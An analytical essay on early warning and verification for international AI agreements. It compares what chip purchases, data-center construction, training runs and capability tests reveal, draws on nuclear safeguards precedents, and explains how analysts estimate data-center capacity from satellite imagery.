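# Early warning from AI inputs versus late confirmation from demonstrated capabilities

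## What can be seen at each stage of building an AI model

Researchers have drafted several international agreements under which states would limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), either by banning the most powerful models or by allowing them only under supervision. Such an agreement needs verification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as confirming that a specific claim is true, for instance a test result or a developer's figure for the computation it used on a model. It also needs early warning, because a state that learns of a violation only after its rival has the forbidden model can do little about it. Chip orders and building sites could give warning well before a model exists, but tests of what the model can do must wait until there is something to test.

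The company VNET is building a campus to house AI computers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia in northern China. In a satellite image from May 6, 2026, building 9 has all its chillers, the machines that remove the computers' heat, and lacks only a roof. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers, lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as the owner and user of the campus's chips, but marks both listings "speculative". VNET has described the campus as oriented toward large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, and as handling requests related to training. Outside observers therefore have a fair idea of how much computing power the campus will hold, and when, but they cannot tell which model, if any, a developer will train in building 9 or what that model will be able to do.

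Whether such an image counts as a warning depends on how early and reliable it is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that verification should ideally provide "early and reliable warning signs", and a footnote to the phrase cites a 1946 report on the international control of atomic energy. In the paper, "early" means that other states find out "before a nation achieved any meaningful unauthorized advantage" in advanced AI, and "reliable" means that a violation would very probably be detected.

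Read strictly, that second definition covers only misses, meaning violations that raise no warning in time. A useful signal must also avoid false alarms, which are warnings raised when there is no violation. A monitor that reported a violation at every new data center would miss very little and so meet the definition, but governments would soon stop listening to it.

### Chips, FLOP, training and inference

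AI models run on specialized chips, mostly GPUs, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One such calculation is called a FLOP, or floating-point operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second measures how fast the chips can do it. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed or unfamiliar stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI chip) with the same computing power. Epoch AI thinks the Ulanqab campus uses Huawei chips and rates those already running at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in fast, low-precision arithmetic. At that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take a little under twelve hours. A real run would take longer, because no large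 run keeps every chip at full speed and much training needs slower, more precise arithmetic. Even so, the campus could in principle repeat one of the largest runs of 2024 within days.

Training produces a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A large training run uses thousands of chips together on one job, whereas inference splits into many small jobs that run mostly independently. Most of the ambiguity in the early signals arises because today's AI chips can do both training and inference, and a data center built for one can often switch to the other.

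Agreements usually try to set limits with a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The paper notes that a rule can set the threshold as total FLOP, which limits a training run, or as FLOP per second, which limits a facility. The threshold stands in for the danger of the model, which is what worries governments, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says only that the size of the main training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk". Compute is a practical measure because inspectors can count chips and hours before anyone can examine a model.

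### Who can look, and with whose consent

Wasil and colleagues sort the methods by the consent they require. A state can use satellites, customs data, electricity figures, financial records and informants without anyone's consent. Arms-control specialists call these national technical means. Inspections of chip factories, data centers and developers require the consent of the state under suspicion. Chips that report their own location or use require the cooperation of the firms that make them.

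Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe devices that inspectors attach to the outside of chips, such as power meters and taps on the network cables. They treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than evidence from the chips, the attached devices and the people who work on a project. They also distinguish declared computing, which the owner has reported, from undeclared computing. Inspectors check whether reports of declared computing are true, but they have to search for undeclared computing, and outside observation is most useful for that search. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think unilateral methods can show the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in power supply, but are of limited use for checking rules about the computations themselves.

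### From the chip factory to release

**Chip manufacture** is the most concentrated stage. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips require, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An outsider can therefore identify the relevant factories. Wasil and colleagues note that an inspector inside a factory could estimate its maximum output from its floor space and number of printing machines, and could take sample chips from the line to check that they meet agreed rules. The manufacturer knows its exact output, but neither it, the inspector nor the outsider knows what the chips will compute, since the eventual user may not have decided.

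**Purchase** links chips to an owner. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. The rest include chips that Epoch AI can attribute only to China as a whole, and others held by small or unknown owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on sales records to fill this gap, on the argument that even a classified state program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument is plausible for chips bought before an agreement, when buyers had less reason to hide their purchases, but weaker for a state that has prepared its evasion. Identifying the owner also may not identify the user, because the owner may rent the chips out.

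Outsiders can see the most during **construction**. In its imagery of the VNET site, Epoch AI identifies the buildings, the electrical substation, on-site and backup power, and the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten consider cooling the feature that best distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. Images can also be used to check a builder's claims. Cleanview, a firm that sells data on the industry, says it checked satellite images of a Fermi America project whose website reported the first stage of construction complete, and found that no data-center building had begun to go up.

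A picture of a data center is limited evidence of a violation, partly because data centers are common. CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* gives Cleanview's count of more than 1,300 data centers operating in the United States and 2,231 more planned or in development. Only about 100 of the operating ones draw 100 megawatts or more at their peak, but even among these, size alone does not identify a violator.

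The other limit is that data centers vary in design. Elsewhere in Ulanqab, the energy company Envision is building a campus called Galaxy. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the campus's cooling system lacks the usual central chiller plant, so an analyst who looks for rows of chillers might underestimate it. Envision (2026) has published the floor area, the power supply and the number of chips the site could support, but Tom's Hardware could not name the two internet companies that are the site's customers. Tom's Hardware also cautions that the finished buildings may not be filled with chips, since American export controls restrict China's access to the best ones.

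At **power-on**, the computers start to draw electricity and give off heat. Wasil and colleagues think infrared imaging is a promising way to find hidden sites, and expect that an accurate measurement of the energy reaching a site would give a rough estimate of its computing power. Outsiders often infer the date of power-on. Epoch AI, for example, estimated when Ulanqab's first building opened by adding a standard fitting-out period to the date the structure was completed. An inspector can get better evidence by counting the chips and matching their serial numbers to the owner's inventory. Neither outsiders nor inspectors learn much this way about what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues judge that power use seen from a distance reveals very little about the computation behind it, though it can expose a data center that a state failed to declare.

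Most agreements would restrict the **training run**, but from outside it may look like any other period of heavy data center use. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let developers spread one run across several data centers, which is one reason they would track chips rather than search for secret buildings. Inspectors with access can compare the owner's log of chip activity with the hours available, rerun parts of the declared work, and check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

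Sensors may help to tell training from inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test on a single chip that caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Detection would be much harder in a hall of many thousands of chips whose owner adapts to the sensor. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts cruder substitutes if states do not trust such monitoring: full visibility into everything the chips run or, as a last resort, switching the chips off while a rival's inspectors watch. Switching them off would also end their ordinary economic use.

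During training, the developer can save a copy of the partly trained model and test it. These tests can provide the first direct evidence of what the model does.

**Post-training** is work done on a model after the main training run, such as fine-tuning it on a narrower set of examples or connecting it to tools. It usually needs far less computing power than the main run, and a different organization may do it in a different place. The developer sees each improvement as it happens, but outsiders can see almost nothing, and an inspector whose mandate covers only large runs may have no right to look.

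During **internal testing and use**, the evidence of a model's capabilities is at its best, but outsiders can see little of it. The developer runs its capability tests and often has its own staff use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into this phase, and that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to others. Before release, however, a model may already be modifying code and launching further training runs, so the advantage that an agreement was meant to prevent can begin at this stage. An inspector with access can test the model directly, but Scher and Thiergart list proving that the tested model is the real one among the main difficulties. They add that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

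After **release**, anyone can try the model, and the evidence becomes public. A state that is secretly violating an agreement has a strong reason not to release its model, so outsiders who wait for a release may never get this evidence.

### Why early signs tend to be ambiguous

An outsider looking at building 9 lacks two kinds of facts. The owner keeps some private, such as the tenant's name, and outsiders can learn these through consent, inspection or informants. Other facts do not exist yet, since the developer may not have settled on a model and could not know its abilities even if it had. No inspection can reveal these. As the project advances, the developer's choices rule out the innocent explanations one by one, but each choice also leaves others less time to respond. Early evidence is less reliable than late evidence mainly because of this second kind of missing fact.

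Early signals tend to be less specific than late ones, but there are exceptions. A developer that declares a large training run in advance and admits inspectors gives a signal that is both fairly early and specific. A late signal can also mislead if inspectors test the wrong model or test it badly.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the agreement forbids. Wasil and colleagues consider two violations, the unauthorized training run and the unauthorized data center. The picture of building 9 is weak evidence that a state has broken a ban on certain training runs, but it could be close to proof of breaking a limit on data centers, because the building would itself be the breach. States can thus get earlier and clearer warning by prohibiting an earlier stage, but the rule would also catch harmless uses. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that rules on the early stages can shape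 the whole industry but are too blunt to solve every problem.

| Stage | Outsider, without consent | Inspector, with access | Developer, owner or manufacturer | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Which firms can make advanced chips | Machines, floor space, sample chips | Exact output | Who will use the chips, and for what |
| Chip purchase | Customs data, company accounts, large payments | Sales records, serial numbers | Orders and plans | Whether the buyer is the user |
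| Construction | Buildings, cooling, substations, power lines | Layout and planned equipment | Design, schedule, tenants | Whether chips will arrive; training or inference |
| Power-on | Heat and electricity use | Installed chips checked against the inventory | Full inventory and connections | What the chips are computing |
| Training run | Heavy power use at most | Activity logs, sensor readings, reruns of declared work | Size of the run; tests of the half-trained model | What the finished model will do |
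| Post-training | Almost nothing | Records and code, if the rules allow | Each gain as it appears | How much further the model can improve |
| Internal testing and use | Leaks and informants | Direct tests of the model | Test results and daily experience | Whether the tests found the model's full ability |
| Release | The model's behavior in public | Comparison with what the developer declared | Reports from users | Abilities nobody has yet drawn out |

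## Working out how much warning a response needs

Whether any of these signs comes early enough depends on how long the other states need to respond. A designer can work this out by choosing the event the agreement must prevent and counting back from it. The calculation is simple, and nuclear inspectors have used versions of it since the 1970s. It is harder to choose the event and to admit how slowly governments act.

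### Counting back from the event

Suppose a state has started to build a data center for a training run that an agreement forbids. Before the other states can stop the run, a monitor must notice the project, inspectors or intelligence services must verify its purpose, governments must decide on a response, officials must carry it out, and the response must take effect. Planners easily forget the last step. A government can sign an order to cut off chip supplies in a day, but a developer with spare chips in a warehouse may not be affected for months.

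The response time, R, is the sum of the five steps:

R = detect + verify + decide + act + take effect

The lead time, L, runs from the signal to the moment the model is complete. A signal gives timely warning only if L is greater than R, the time a response needs, and the slack is L minus R. The time left to respond shrinks while governments check the signal and decide what to do. If a signal has a lead time of eight months and governments spend three of them on checks and meetings, five months remain in which a response can still change the outcome.

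Adding up the steps overstates the time needed if governments overlap them, for instance by drafting sanctions while inspectors are still checking. An agreement can also shorten the decision by specifying in advance the response to each finding. R should still be a high estimate rather than an average one. If a response typically takes six months, about half of responses will take longer, and a system that gives only six months' warning will fail in those cases.

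Even the first step, recognizing what is being built, takes time for something as large as a data center. Epoch AI can get a low-resolution satellite picture of a site roughly every three days, but weather can hide the ground and high-resolution pictures are available only occasionally. Weeks may pass before an analyst can tell a data center from a warehouse.

### Which event counts as too late

The obvious deadline for a response is the end of the training run. Until then, other states can still halt the run, and the developer has not yet got the full benefit of its computing. The date is slightly arbitrary, because a developer can save and use a partly trained model some weeks earlier. A cautious designer would therefore set an earlier deadline.

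Copying a model's weights cannot be reversed. A model is a set of files, so once a state keeps copies in several places, closing the data center does not remove the model, and inspectors cannot reliably show that every copy is gone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore treats detecting a run after training and copying as information, not warning. Because copying is quick and can happen on or before the last day of the run, the deadline for preventing it falls at completion or a little earlier.

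A designer who mainly fears harm from how the model is used, such as cyberattacks, might set the deadline at the model's first use, which would add the months the developer spends testing. That gain is doubtful, because the developer may already be using the model for its own research during testing.

The deadline could also be the moment after which rivals can no longer catch up, which is close to what Wasil and colleagues mean by "early". Even a late alarm would help rivals that could build an equal model within a few months, because they could start at once. But it would help little if the violator could use its new model to speed up its research and pull further ahead. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, and the appeal of a warning agreement depends on the answer. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only where neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting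 monopoly.

The end of the run is the most practical of these dates. It is close to the point of no return, and inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and the size of the run.

### How nuclear control set its deadlines

In January 1946 a US State Department committee appointed five consultants to study the control of atomic energy. Wasil and colleagues cite their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The consultants called for "danger signals" that come early enough for other nations, alone or together, to take appropriate action, so they judged how much warning was enough by what the responders would need.

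The consultants used the same idea to decide which activities to leave to individual states. They wanted an international authority to run the uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. States could have their own power reactors if these ran on denatured fuel, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with other material so that it does not readily explode. A state that seized such fuel would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive by-products and then the added material, and build a weapons plant. Barnard and colleagues estimated that making a small number of bombs this way might take two or three years, so they considered the reactors safe under light supervision.

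The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, defines two quantities for this problem in the 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. The agency assumes that the state already has the workshops, has tested the process, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly.

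| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

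The IAEA calls these timeliness detection goals, and they determine how often inspectors visit. The agency may allow longer intervals between visits in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The 2022 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary keeps the quantities and conversion times, and defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon.

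The goals allow time for detection but almost none for the rest of the response. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) found the agency's estimate of the time needed to turn metal into bomb parts reasonable, since Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month detection goal is longer than that, so a state that diverted metal just after an inspection could have had its bomb parts for about three weeks before inspectors returned a month later. Cochran added that a month is also too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would not have time to report to its Board of Governors and the Board to the UN Security Council.

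According to Cochran, the figures began in 1977 as an expert group's provisional guidelines, and actual inspections are less frequent than the goals imply. The goals may still deter a state that fears early discovery, even if nobody could stop it in time. They are a poor model for preventing the event itself, because they compare L with only the first of R's five terms.

The U.S. Congress gave more weight to the response in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Before the Secretary of Energy lets a new foreign plant reprocess used U.S.-supplied reactor fuel to extract plutonium, he and the Secretary of State must judge that this will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give the most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion "well in advance" of the time when the other state could make a bomb. The same words remain in the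 U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* provisions. Congress did not say how many weeks or months of warning it meant.

Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, quotes Senator Glenn, a principal sponsor of the bill, who thought no part of it mattered more for preventing proliferation than the timely warning standard. Greenberg argues that over the next two decades the executive branch dismantled the controls by consenting to reprocessing for long periods in advance, and the United States kept little say over used fuel in Japan and Europe. The GAO, which audits for Congress, found the executive branch's reading of the standard legally permissible in a case about Sweden, but concluded in a case about Japan that a proposed agreement did not meet the standard. The law gave no figure for how much warning was enough, so officials had wide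 room to decide what counted as timely.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked with a figure for breakout time, which usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb if it ignored all limits. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the terms the parties settled in Lausanne as the basis for a final text. PBS reported that these terms would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, though it loosely described breakout time as the time to produce a weapon.

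According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Nuclear History*, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and to let only 5,060 of them enrich. It also agreed to cut its low-enriched uranium from 10,000 kg to 300 kg. With fewer machines and less starting material, Iran would need longer to produce the same amount of weapon-grade uranium. The negotiators had made L longer by limiting equipment that Iran already owned.

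They were less clear about R. President Obama said that sanctions could always snap back, but PBS pointed out that the American fact sheet also described a process for resolving disputes. Any weeks governments spent in that process would be subtracted from the year.

### A worked example for AI

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe a real project. A developer takes 24 months to build a data center, 4 months to train the forbidden model and 2 months to test it. The other states need 6 months for a full response, and the deadline is the end of the training run, in month 28.

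| Signal | Month | Lead time | Slack against a 6-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-breaking | 0 | 28 months | 22 months to spare |
| Start of the run | 24 | 4 months | 2 months short |
| End of the run | 28 | 0 | 6 months short |
| Test results | 30 | −2 months | 8 months short |

Of the four signals, only ground-breaking comes early enough. The test results are by far the most informative about the model, but they arrive two months after the deadline.

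Suppose the six months consist of half a month to detect the project, one and a half to verify its purpose, one to decide, one to act and two for the measure to take effect. If we count back, the measure must be in place by month 26, officials must start to carry it out by month 25, and governments must start to deliberate by month 24. The training run starts in month 24, so inspectors have to finish their checks by the day it begins. The first sign must therefore appear by month 22, when the developer is still fitting out the building.

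A signal from late in construction could still meet that date. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. On that assumption, the roof would be finished about nine months before the model is complete, which leaves three months of slack. The roof of Building 9 at Ulanqab was nearly finished in May 2026.

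If the states decide that only first use matters, and the developer waits for its test results, the deadline moves to month 30. Even then, a response that begins when the run starts would take all six months available, so any delay would make it too late.

The 22 months of slack after ground-breaking mean the states do not have to accuse anyone based on a building site alone. They can use the time to carry out inspections, check purchase records and question the owner, but they cannot wait for better evidence past the fixed last date for starting a response.

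### When the chips are already installed

The result changes if the chips are already in place, connected and powered, because the state built the data center before the agreement or for a lawful purpose. Ground-breaking is then no longer a signal, and the earliest sign is the start of the run. That gives a lead time of four months, but the response takes six, so none of the signals in the example is timely.

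Cochran describes a similar jump for plutonium. He cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study estimating that a crude plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel could be running four to six months after construction began and produce its first ten kilograms about a week later. For a state with no such plant, the months of construction are part of the warning. But Cochran argues that a state already operating a declared plant could divert plutonium during normal work without detection, and its conversion time drops to the one to three weeks that the IAEA allows for separated compounds.

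For AI, the computing capacity is now usually already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten report roughly 20 million leading AI chips. If those already running at Ulanqab could use a quarter of their nominal speed in training, which is again an assumption, they would complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the largest runs of 2024, in about 19 days, and about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> in four months. An agreement signed now would therefore begin with many data centers that could be used to break it without further construction. Construction would still give warning of growth beyond the present fleet, which matters if the forbidden model needs far more computing than anyone has today.

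The only signal that can come before a run on installed chips is notice from the developer. How early it must come follows from the same subtraction:

minimum notice = response time − length of the run

In the example, the notice needed is two months, plus any slack. A shorter run needs longer notice, so a developer that could train the model in one month would have to declare the run at least five months before starting. Requiring the same notice from every developer would give the least protection against those with the most chips, because they can finish soonest.

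A state that intends to cheat will not declare its run. The rule still helps a little, because it makes any large undeclared run a violation, whatever its purpose. Barnard and colleagues thought it much easier to discover a prohibited operation than to detect unlawful use of a lawful one. Monitors face the harder task when a secret run uses installed chips, because the data center itself is allowed to operate. Even if they notice the run on its first day, they have at most four months of warning.

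Governments can also bring R below four months by agreeing in advance on the evidence they will accept and the measures they will take, or they can lengthen the run, as the Iran negotiators lengthened breakout time. If an agreement halved the number of chips a developer could use on one job, the same run would take about eight months, and its start would be a timely signal with two months to spare. The cap would also slow lawful projects, and it would work only if developers could not secretly spread a run over several sites.

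### How progress shrinks the window

AI systems improve during the months that states take to respond, though the discussion so far has held the forbidden model fixed. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this improvement with the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR (2026) found in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates lie between the two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 percent success. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, puts the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

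If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/D</sup> in t months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, during a six-month response, and by a factor of 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, during a 24-month building project.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 6-month response | Growth during a 24-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 times | Nearly 300 times |
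| 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 13 times |

If the best models could do one-hour tasks when construction of the data center began, then on the four-month trend they could do 64-hour tasks when it opened. So an estimate made at the start of construction of what the data center will produce will probably be far out of date by the time the run starts.

Faster progress also brings the deadline closer when the aim is to prevent models from reaching a certain level of ability. Suppose governments agree that a model becomes dangerous at eight times the present horizon, which is three doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, they have twelve months, and a six-month response uses half of that time. If each takes 89 days, they have about nine months, which leaves fewer than three to spare. If each takes 196 days, they have about nineteen months and can wait for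 better evidence before responding.

Nobody knows this number well. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models of 2026 have already reached that point. The table's last column extends the trend for two more years, beyond what METR can now measure. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The trend comes from years in which developers competed freely, so an agreement that held back training should slow it, though nobody can say by how much. A designer should do the calculation with several doubling times and leave enough slack for the shortest.

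The result will not stay valid for long. Greenberg objects to thirty-year consents for reprocessing because no official can judge the risk of proliferation decades ahead, and insists that officials reapply the timely-warning standard periodically. For AI, officials would have to do this much more often. If horizons double every four months and governments review their response window once a year, by the end of each year they will be relying on a calculation made when the best models could handle tasks only an eighth as long.

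## Reading chip purchases and data-center construction

In the 28-month example, ground-breaking left 22 months to spare, but only if monitors noticed the site on its first day and knew what the builder was putting there. In practice, analysts have to find the site, work out how much computing it will hold and estimate when it will open. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization does this for its data center catalog, mostly from public sources, and describes some of its mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect, so the catalog indicates the minimum that outsiders can do.

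### From cleared land to a count of chips

To find data centers, Epoch AI's analysts usually start by collecting company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other organizations' lists of data centers, and then look for each site in satellite images. For example, The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some of these were in Madison County, they scanned images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. The analysts also came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio.

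From above, a warehouse or a factory can look much like a data center. The analysts therefore look for three features together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Their layout varies by country. American substations usually stand in the open on a gray slab, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with only the cables showing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

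Analysts use free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to date construction work. The images are coarse, at ten meters per pixel, but they show when crews clear the land and put up buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which analysts usually have to buy. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At those prices, watching a known site is cheap, but searching a whole country would be very expensive.

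Cooling equipment is the best outside clue to a data center's amount of computing. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity must roughly match the computers' power demand. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, that is about 212 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

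Two formulas turn cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computers draw. The cooling overhead corrects for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also removes. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

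A third formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 allows for the rest of the server and the other computing equipment in the building. This step requires knowing which chip is inside, which satellite images can't show. If the operator has not disclosed the chip, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was acquiring one quarter earlier. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

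Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and each chip draws one kilowatt. The building then holds about 57,000 chips. That is 115,000 H100-equivalents if each chip is twice as fast as an H100, and half as many if each is only as fast as an H100. Images of the building would be identical in both cases. Only purchase records, a disclosure or an inspection can show which chips are inside. This is one reason to read construction and chip sales together.

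Permits provide another check. Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so American builders normally need an air-quality permit that lists the generators' number and capacity. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings still to come, so they can reveal plans that images can't. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that put power capacity between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Permitting practices vary among local governments and even more among countries, so monitors may not be able to use permits outside the United States.

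### How far off the estimates can be

Based on manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it could only compare the model's estimate with another kind, such as one based on the number of chips, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 or less.

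Epoch AI's newer estimates are closer still, at 77 to 118 percent of the reference values, and it expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. But Epoch had initially found larger errors and adjusted its model to fit those same reference values, so the narrower range partly reflects how well the model fits cases whose answers the analysts already knew. Sites not used in the adjustment would be a harder test.

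All these ranges assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not apply to Amazon's standard data center building, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

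An error of a factor of 1.4 matters more the closer a site is to the limit. If an agreement allowed a facility 100,000 H100-equivalents, a site estimated at 500,000 would be well over the limit even if the power estimate were too high by that factor. An estimate of 80,000 would not show whether the site complied, since a true value 1.4 times as high would be 112,000. Governments could reserve inspections for sites near the limit. The factor of 1.4 covers only the power estimate, and a wrong guess about the type of chip would be a separate error.

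Missing a site entirely is a bigger worry than misjudging the size of a known one. Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covers 45 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had put the share at about 15 percent, all of it in 13 American sites. The analysts concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and they set out to cover the United States first. Much of the remaining capacity is therefore in data centers they have not looked for, so neither share is a detection rate.

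Still, relying on news and announcements is a weakness for treaty monitoring, because a violator will not publicize its work. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. In response, the Federation concedes that no image shows the chips, but thinks that images can verify construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. It points out that an analyst may be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of computers a hall will hold, if the images were taken before the roof was finished.

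### How long a site takes to build

Epoch AI records three milestones for each large American site. The first is the start of construction, when crews visibly begin clearing land or building. The second is the start of operation, dated to the first sign of live electrical load or, if there is none, to 150 days after the roof is finished, the usual interval. The third is the date when the whole campus can draw one gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes.

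Among the data centers that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. These times were largely forecasts, since Epoch AI expected the first five sites to reach a gigawatt during 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 data center.

One gigawatt may be the wrong milestone for early warning. A campus like Abilene, at 147 megawatts per building, needs about seven buildings to reach it, but a developer whose forbidden run fits in one building can start once that building is ready. Sites open in stages, sometimes far apart. Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater's first phase would start operating in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027, 18 months later.

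Lead time can be much shorter when a campus opens in stages. With a 12-month build, a four-month training run and a six-month response, states that start responding at ground-breaking finish ten months before the run ends. If the first building opens after six months and is big enough for the run, they finish only four months before. The size of run that an agreement forbids therefore also determines how much of a campus can be built before monitors must act.

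Announced construction dates are a poor substitute for observing the site. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists checked the company's claims against satellite images. An image from the day before the announcement confirmed that crews had started to disturb the ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

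The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". A skeptic could still have doubted the original date without buying any images, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning and Khazna had promised to finish in 15. Companies also use "operational" loosely. According to Epoch AI, some mean the date a site starts to draw power, and others mean the date its computers first come online.

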